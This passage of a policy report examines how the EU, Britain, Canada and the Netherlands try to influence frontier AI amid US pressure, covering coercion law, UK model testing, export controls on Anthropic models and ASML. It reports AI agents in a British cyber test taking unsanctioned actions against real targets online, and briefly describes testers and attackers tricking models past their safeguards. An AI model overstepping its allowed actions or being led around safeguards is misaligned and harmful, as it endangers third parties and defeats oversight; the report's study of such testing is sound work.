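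The complaint is weakest against the AI Act. The Act bases its threshold for stricter duties on the computation used in training, which is a rough guide to what a model can do. Its basic duties also bind the French company Mistral, which was among those asking for a delay. The United States may retaliate anyway. Lancieri expects companies to behave strategically when governments compete over AI regulation, and sometimes to capture the rules. A developer facing a European fine has good reason to present it in Washington as an attack on America, whatever the fine is for. After it was fined in July 2026, Google thanked the administration for its "engagement".

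### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. An American offer to lower steel tariffs only if the EU softens a competition law fits that description well.

The Commission investigates first, normally for up to four months. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, then decide whether coercion exists, normally within another eight weeks. If talks with the foreign government fail, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or limit intellectual property rights. The power over services matters most here because the EU buys far more services from the United States than it sells there. It sells the United States more goods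 than it buys, so it would tend to lose a tariff war.

By November 2026 the EU had apparently never used the law against anyone. Lukas Schaupp's GTPO paper *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* attributes this to the required vote on whether coercion exists. That vote needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland have about 37 per cent, so together they could block a finding that an American threat is coercion. The paper proposes that the Commission make this finding alone while member states keep control over the response.

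*Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the constraint is political. The two positions are only partly compatible. A quicker procedure would stop a hesitant minority from blocking the first step, but the same governments could still refuse to support countermeasures, and Washington would know that.

In the bargaining model, a credible threat of countermeasures can change whether a state enforces its rule. In the earlier example, the state gave up a rule worth 60 because it expected to lose 70, made up of 40 from retaliation (a 10 per cent chance of losing 400) and 30 from going without the service. Suppose the threat of countermeasures cuts the chance of retaliation to 5 per cent. The expected loss from retaliation falls to 20 and the total to 50, so the state enforces the rule. If the United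 States answers countermeasures with more of its own, doubling the damage to 800, the total returns to 70 and the state gives up the rule again.

Escalation is a serious risk for Europe. Restrictions on American cloud or AI services would also hurt the Europeans who use them, and the United States could retaliate outside trade, for instance by withholding military support or access to AI models. A narrower measure, such as excluding some American companies from public contracts, would hurt Europeans less and be easier to carry out. The Commission promised in June to respond quickly and firmly to defend its "regulatory autonomy", according to 惠, but a law that takes about six months to produce its first finding allows little quick action.

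Giving up digital rules does not guarantee relief from American tariffs either. In November 2026 Greer's office found fault with manufacturing practices in 14 economies (USTR, 2026). It has proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The case does not concern digital rules, so the EU could face the tariff even if it stopped enforcing all of them.

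Canada has much less power to retaliate. It put tariffs on American goods in 2025 and removed many of them that September, even though the United States had not lifted its own. In October 2026 Canada was close to a digital trade agreement with the EU, according to Law360's *EU, Canada Aim To Finalize Digital Trade Deal*. There is no sign that the agreement would commit either side to retaliate on the other's behalf.

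## Influence without binding law: Britain's AI Security Institute and Canada's demands on OpenAI

Britain has no frontier AI law that could provoke US retaliation. It tries to influence developers through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models with the developers' permission. Canada had no such law either when it pressed OpenAI for changes after a mass shooting in February 2026. Both governments got some cooperation from the companies, but neither could have forced it.

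### The institute and its access to models

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute has over a hundred technical experts, far more than the EU unit that evaluates models.

Its annual budget is harder to establish. The AI Security Institute mentions more than £15 million in research grants. Hacker and colleagues' figure of 116 million euros probably comes from the £100 million in initial, rather than annual, funding that the government announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute.

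Developers have never had a legal duty to let the institute test their models. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, several agreed to testing before release, but the following year Computer Weekly reported that MPs were concerned the institute had been unable to get some models. Access later improved. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and its American counterpart "deep system access", according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to submit models to both institutes, though reports differ on whether Google and xAI signed with the British one.

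The AI Security Institute's tests cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). A capability test might measure how far a novice could get towards making a dangerous chemical with a model's help. In a safeguard test, the institute tries to trick the model into giving help it should refuse. The institute can test a released model much as any customer could, but it needs the developer's help to run a version without the usual refusals or to see how the filters scored a request.

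The AI Security Institute tells developers much more than it tells the public. It has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because it depends on the companies' goodwill and a full account of a successful attack would help criminals. In 2024 it reported results for four models from major companies without naming the models. Its first trends report, in December 2025, summarised two years of testing.

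Developers benefit from this arrangement because specialists test their models for free. Some of these specialists may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that the companies don't, and developers can mention the tests when customers ask about safety. Cooperation may also have helped them avoid legislation. In return, they give up some engineers' time and accept a small risk that an unreleased model will leak. This is worthwhile for them as long as their own government does not object.

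### What the tests changed

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI: informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. The best evidence that it helps developers comes from the companies. In 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic said government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that its filters missed them. The company redesigned the filtering system instead of just blocking that method. Anthropic credited the British and American institutes together, so it's unclear how much of this was Britain's work.

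These accounts are fairly credible, since admitting that outsiders beat its safeguards doesn't make a company look good. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and readers cannot check how well the fixes worked. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a government annual report that gives a larger total of dozens of vulnerabilities that the institute found before release.

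All the known changes are to safeguards. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute's findings.

### The agents that went beyond a test

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cyber security challenge and ran it 122 times with several models. It found that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and it counted 19 such actions in total. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the institute identified no resulting harm.

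Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent. The public versions of these models would not necessarily misbehave as often, because every run used the same challenge and the agents had internet access, credentials and reduced safeguards. The institute ran the test itself, so the British government learned about the behaviour first-hand, and the institute could investigate it and publish an account that neither company controlled. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, officials in Brussels had to rely on what OpenAI told them.

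A state that wants access to dangerous models must also be able to contain them, and the institute made a mistake that it would have criticised in a developer. The runs began on 25 July, but its security team noticed the unusual data transfers only on the 28th. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### The American request to withhold models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. President Trump had met Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York two days earlier. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reports that a British official confirmed it. A US official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're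 American companies".

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. OpenAI declined to comment.

The White House soon reversed its position. According to an 11 October report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the institute early access. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the press reports of its start and end.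 The institute probably went without access for longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

The White House does not seem to have needed a legal order to interrupt the testing. A developer depends on its home government for much more than Britain can offer, including contracts and permission to export. The institute therefore needs permission from the company and, in practice, from Washington to see an unreleased American model.

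### Britain's promised law

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and it made a similar promise in that year's King's Speech after winning the election. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a further government promise to consult on the rules "shortly" and to put the institute on a statutory footing. In March 2025, a minister told Parliament that the government still intended to legislate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

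By October 2025 the government was less definite. Asked whether it planned to give the institute binding powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), found that the government had not introduced a bill on frontier models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not used it.

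The incidents of summer 2026 put pressure on the government to do more. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee in a letter on 23 September that he was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

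The Cabinet Office announced that day only that the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Three days earlier, Trump's AI task force had gone further and said that developers must report security incidents with their models, even though the administration had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements.

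### Whether to make access compulsory

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes a detailed case for a law. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before its release or learn of an incident, or that a company will act if it disagrees with the government about a model's safety. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their use.

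The Tony Blair Institute wants a narrow law on frontier AI but opposes turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The worry is reasonable, since an engineer who knows that a finding could lead to a fine will probably consult a lawyer before sharing anything voluntarily. Parliament could give the powers to a separate regulator and keep the AI Security Institute as an adviser, but companies would still know that its findings might reach the regulator.

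Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access and instead help build a British industry of firms that test AI, and do more research on how to verify developers' claims. Several other national institutes already use the British institute's testing software, Inspect. These changes would give Britain some influence that Washington could not interrupt so easily, but they would do little to warn the government about a model that nobody outside the developer has tested.

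A law on access might not have helped in September. If Britain had banned the sale of any frontier model that the institute had not tested, Anthropic would have lost nothing, because it was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. To get that model, Britain would have had to threaten Anthropic's other products, and the company would have had to weigh British law against the wishes of its own government. In the bargaining model, the American request raises C by whatever the company expects to lose by displeasing the US government.

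A compulsory rule would be more useful against a developer that wants to sell in Britain and merely finds testing inconvenient. The EU already has such a rule.

### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over troubling posts, some describing gun violence, but did not tell the police until after the killings. CFJC Today's *Ministers raise prospect of new AI safety regulations as shooting questions mount* reports OpenAI's explanation that the posts had not shown credible or imminent planning. She had a second account, so the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT.

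After the Wall Street Journal revealed the ban, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa for a meeting on 24 February. Solomon said afterwards that they had brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quoted him as wanting AI companies to report credible signs of violence "in a timely and responsible way". The Logic reported that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened that ministers would legislate through two planned bills on privacy and online harms if OpenAI did not change quickly.

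In a letter to Solomon that week, OpenAI acknowledged that Canadians expected "continued concrete action" and said it had changed its protocol for referring violent cases to the police. On 26 February the company admitted that under its current thresholds it would have reported the shooter's account, according to Global News.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Solomon in early March and agreed to further steps, including a direct point of contact, presumably for the police. They reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts help decide which conversations should go to the police. paNOW, a Canadian news site, reported that Solomon would also ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise him.

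OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had made the changes "over the past several months", before the meeting in Ottawa. Canadian ministers therefore deserve less credit for the new thresholds than for the additional commitments and the company's public admission that its current rules would have produced a different decision. The admission was useful because it gave Canadians a standard by which to judge OpenAI next time.

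Ministers did not act quickly on Fraser's threat. On 30 April Solomon said the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate, and he warned that "Hard cases make bad laws", according to Lethbridge News Now (2026). More than two months after the first meeting, the Canadian institute was still trying to get access to the company's safety protocols. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objected that proposals to restrict people's access to chatbots would not close the gap the shooting had exposed. Such restrictions do not specify what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour.

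A duty to report would also have drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 Canadians a year describe violent scenarios to ChatGPT and that one of them is planning an attack. If OpenAI reported all of them, the police would get 999 false leads, many about people who were writing fiction or in distress. If it reported only those who named a place and a date, it might miss the attacker. Reasonable people will disagree about the right threshold, but parliaments normally make this sort of decision about privacy and public safety. Without a law, OpenAI sets the threshold for Canada and can change it at any time.

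### Evaluation without a power to block

Britain's AI Security Institute can tell developers about flaws they have not found, so its help is useful even when no politician is paying attention. Canadian ministers, who had no such knowledge to offer, made it embarrassing for OpenAI to do nothing, which a government can do only while the public is angry. Britain can also check the results better, because its testers can attack a safeguard again after a company says it has fixed it. Canada has to rely on OpenAI's account of how it applies its thresholds unless the company lets Canadian experts check.

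Evaluation of this kind gives Britain partial autonomy. The institute has influenced how developers build safeguards, which also helps protect users in other countries, but it cannot enforce anything. If it considered a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, ministers could warn the public and stop government departments from buying the model, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else in Britain. The committee's proposed power to halt a release would solve this problem only in the British market.

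The interruption in September is a bigger problem for the claim that Britain has autonomy, because the institute lost its influence over new models as soon as another government asked for it to stop. Its staff kept their skills and tools. They could still test a model once it went on sale in Britain, but by then criminals could use it too.

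## The American order that cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The order had legal force, and customers worldwide, including Americans, lost models they were already using. By contrast, the White House's later request about British testing was informal and concerned unreleased models.

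### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software.

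A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Older Claude models stayed available.

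Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put the number of trusted partners at more than 100 companies and institutions.

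The department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The terms are less clear than the date. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic listed its commitments as follows:

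- early access for government testers to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards
- advance copies of its reports on misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic said some of this was existing work and some was new. The government doesn't seem to have published its own list, so it is hard to say which items were conditions. Lutnick wrote only that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

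Anthropic also added a filter that blocks, in over 99 per cent of cases, the behaviour that had worried the government. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so a decision in Washington made the product slightly less helpful for users everywhere.

Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government on extending the model to international partners. The government still had a say over Anthropic's foreign customers, though it no longer required a licence. The public models have not faced similar restrictions since. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone in September, and its successor, Fable 5.2, is on general sale.

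### The disputed reason

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber security safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A White House official quoted by IAPP called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

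Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later tested several of those models, including some much weaker than Fable 5, and said they matched the results in Amazon's report. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so requiring them of every developer would stop all new releases.

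If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the order did little to improve security, because an attacker could have used another model. But the company ran the comparison itself, and officials may have worried about what else the weakness could let an attacker do.

Some critics suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. The government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other developers. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which makes it less likely that a grudge alone explains the order.

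Anthropic complained that the June order had no safeguards against arbitrary decisions, but it did not object to the government having the power to block models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, with such safeguards.

### How an export rule came to cover a chatbot

Export controls are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers most of them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein,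 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The order covered people in California because of the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in San Francisco, the designs count as exported to France. The rule doesn't treat permanent residents as foreigners.

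It is doubtful that chatting with an AI model is an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

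The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for requiring a licence to serve civilians in Canada.

The government has two main arguments in reply. Rozenshtein points out that controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This is a reasonable argument for controlling certain answers, but a poor one for banning every conversation unless the model's filters are useless. The second argument concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

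A court may never decide whether the department exceeded its authority. Legion, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had. The controls ended a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to undo. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating. That is probably good advice for a company that wants to restore access to its product, but it leaves the government free to use the same doubtful power again.

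### A home state's order compared with those of deploying states

| Measure | Time to take effect | Where it applied | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Hours | Worldwide | Private letter, without a hearing or published criteria |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | One day | Italy | Public order by one official, then published conditions |
| Brazil's block of X, 2024 | Two days after an ultimatum | Brazil | One judge's order, which a panel upheld three days later |
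| Dutch order on Grok, 2026 | Seven weeks after a first letter | Dutch residents, with wider practical effects | Judge heard both sides and gave reasons |
| EU recall under the AI Act | Not yet used | EU | Developer can offer commitments first |

Italy acted nearly as fast as the United States, so speed alone doesn't distinguish a company's home state. The larger differences are how far the order applies and what the company can do about it. OpenAI could leave Italy and keep selling everywhere else, but Anthropic could not limit its losses by leaving the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. Wilful breaches of the export control act carry up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic's managers could not avoid that risk by staying in their own country, as Clearview's could with prosecution in Europe.

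Anthropic also had fewer legal protections than most of the foreign companies in the table. The export control act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. A challenger must therefore make a more basic argument, such as Legion's claim that the department went beyond the statute. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the government has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies.

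The order hurt the United States because it affected Americans too. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computer networks, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. These drawbacks gave Washington a reason to settle quickly.

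The US government might find a future order easier to sustain. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreigners, it can cut them off while Americans keep their access, and the government will face less domestic pressure to lift the order.

Excluding foreigners would still hurt the developers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that the order locked out most of their engineers. That conclusion is overstated, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents. But the order did apply to some of the people Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem.

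### What allied governments lost and asked for

Foreign interest in Mythos predated the order. In April Anthropic introduced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. It then widened access to organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and said it had talked with governments about how the model was changing cyber security. By June it had given access to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

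Those institutions apparently kept the preview, because the order named only the two newer models. Allies lost the most capable version and any confidence that they would get the next one. The British AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release but reportedly lost access too, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* in the newsletter Consensus Drift.

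The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. DW reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, called for "broad and inclusive" access. President Macron welcomed American recognition that the models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that Europeans would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight.

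The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models for cyber defence. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the partners could be countries or companies. Nine days later Lutnick's letter used the same phrase, but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 were American. Allied complaints may have encouraged Washington to settle, but Anthropic announced commitments only to the US government and the industry. None of them promised foreign governments notice or consultation before another shutdown.

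Macron's threat to buy elsewhere was the main pressure that allies applied in public, and it depended on there being another supplier. He promised more money for French AI, and Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo economic institute, called for more European data centres and chip factories. Commercial rivals moved faster, and Graylin and Rosenwasser describe new models from the Chinese company Z.ai, the city of Rio de Janeiro and Japan's Sakana as responses to the order. The first two appeared within two days of it, which is too soon to train a large model, so the order can only have affected their release dates and advertising.

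Christakis, who also criticized the Rome court's ruling on OpenAI, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might be a legitimate response to a security problem or a mistaken one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order treated all foreigners alike. But a European hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it regardless of the motive, and officials considered an exception for a close ally and decided against it when they refused Britain's request.

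### Three American positions on other countries' AI sovereignty

While the order was in force, other parts of the US government were still telling foreigners how to achieve AI sovereignty. *Consensus Drift* identifies three positions.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, told governments at a summit in India in February that they could have sovereign AI by adopting American technology. He said that they would keep control of their data, infrastructure and models, and that their leading companies could join the American export packages.

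On 23 June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called digital sovereignty a trap. He argued that countries trying to own everything will produce small copies of last year's breakthroughs. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", the power to create something new within trusted coalitions such as the US-led Pax Silica.

The Commerce Department published no theory, but its order implied that Washington decides which foreigners may use the best American models.

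Kratsios and Helberg disagree less than their language suggests, because both want partners to work with American companies instead of building everything themselves. Neither said whether the United States would keep supplying those partners. Kratsios's promise of control is believable when a country owns the data centre and holds the parameters of the model running there, but not for Claude, which runs on servers that Anthropic or an American cloud company controls.

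Consensus Drift recommends that the United States add an assurance that partners will keep their access, with an exception for countries that become adversaries. The exception is reasonable, but it would need published criteria, because in June the government treated Britain and Canada the same way as Russia.

The US government is more careful about its own supply of AI models. In a June memorandum, the president told American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this is much the same advice they give to countries that depend on the United States.

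### Access as part of national cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a foreign government can now take it away. The American order in June proved the second claim, but the first depends on how much the best models help attackers and defenders.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had tricked one of the company's models into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the group broke into a few of the organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best public model 18 months earlier.

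Their best example of defensive use is a Google system that found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

When a country's defenders lose access to a model, attackers can still reach it through stolen accounts or use open-weight models instead. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed a simulated break-in to a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. On a harder test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved for about 20. A country without those closed models would therefore have weaker tools for finding its own flaws than an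 attacker who still had them.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful attacks still exploit old problems such as unpatched software and default passwords. They call the danger prospective and say that a poor country would almost certainly gain more from basic security than from training a model. They also don't identify any attack that succeeded because a defender lost Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June. The cutoff lasted only eighteen days, and defenders still had older models.

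They also consider whether AI's hacking ability might level off, since no public model could finish the British centre's simulated attack in March. But in the July tests, on a different simulated network, closed models finished most of the time, which makes a plateau look less likely and strengthens their argument.

The argument is persuasive for agencies and companies that search for unknown flaws in power grids, banks or operating systems, because a better model may find flaws that a weaker one misses, and losing it for months would matter. It is much less persuasive for a town council that hasn't updated its computers.

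Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using at least two suppliers, preferably based in different countries, and storing an open-weight model as a fallback. They also want governments to negotiate for advance consultation, exemptions for allies and published criteria for any future restriction. A contract with Anthropic could not provide these, because the company has to obey the US government whatever it has promised customers.

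Even a promise from Washington might not be enough. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite its alliance with Washington, Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

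## The Netherlands, ASML and the use of supply-chain leverage

The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which developers use to train their models. ASML is the best-known example of a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding it would stop the rest of the chain. If any middle power could use a chokepoint to influence frontier AI, it should be the Netherlands. So far, though, the Netherlands has mostly been the one under pressure, because the United States has used ASML's dependence on American technology to shape Dutch export policy.

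### What ASML's machines do

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material. The light hardens or softens parts of the coating, a wash removes the soft parts, and a chemical etches the pattern into the wafer underneath. The factory repeats this for each layer.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features on a chip. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and beyond. A laser produces this light by hitting droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can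 make.

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on ASML's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic buy or rent the finished chips. ASML has no direct leverage over either developer, and a Dutch threat would affect them only through companies in Taiwan and elsewhere.

ASML has no competitor in EUV, and only Japan's Nikon competes with it in DUV immersion. Canon has worked for years on a machine that stamps circuits onto wafers, but the stamps wear out too quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML had record sales of 11.7 billion euros and a net profit of 5 billion (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to add 30 per cent in 2027, bringing it to about 85. A further 30 per cent in 2028 would bring it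 to about 110. The company still does not expect to meet demand in either year (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026).

### How the Netherlands came to restrict exports to China

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Dylan used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute and interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials.

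| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Kept EUV machines out of China |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, then asked allies to do the same |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for the most precise DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Required American licences for some less precise ASML machines, if customers would use them to make advanced chips |
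| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revoked licences for two advanced DUV models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Required Dutch licences for the less precise machines too |
| December 2024 | United States | Extended its control over ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

Four of these decisions were formally Dutch, but the Netherlands would not have made the later ones when it did without American pressure. President Biden raised the DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. One former US official told Dylan that the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to". In 2024 the Dutch regained the power to license these machines themselves, but they did so by adopting the American rule as their own, which shows how little freedom they had to set their own policy.

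The Dutch government gained some time by licensing ASML in September 2023 to continue some shipments until January 2024, and Chinese customers bought what they could. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. American officials objected, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences.

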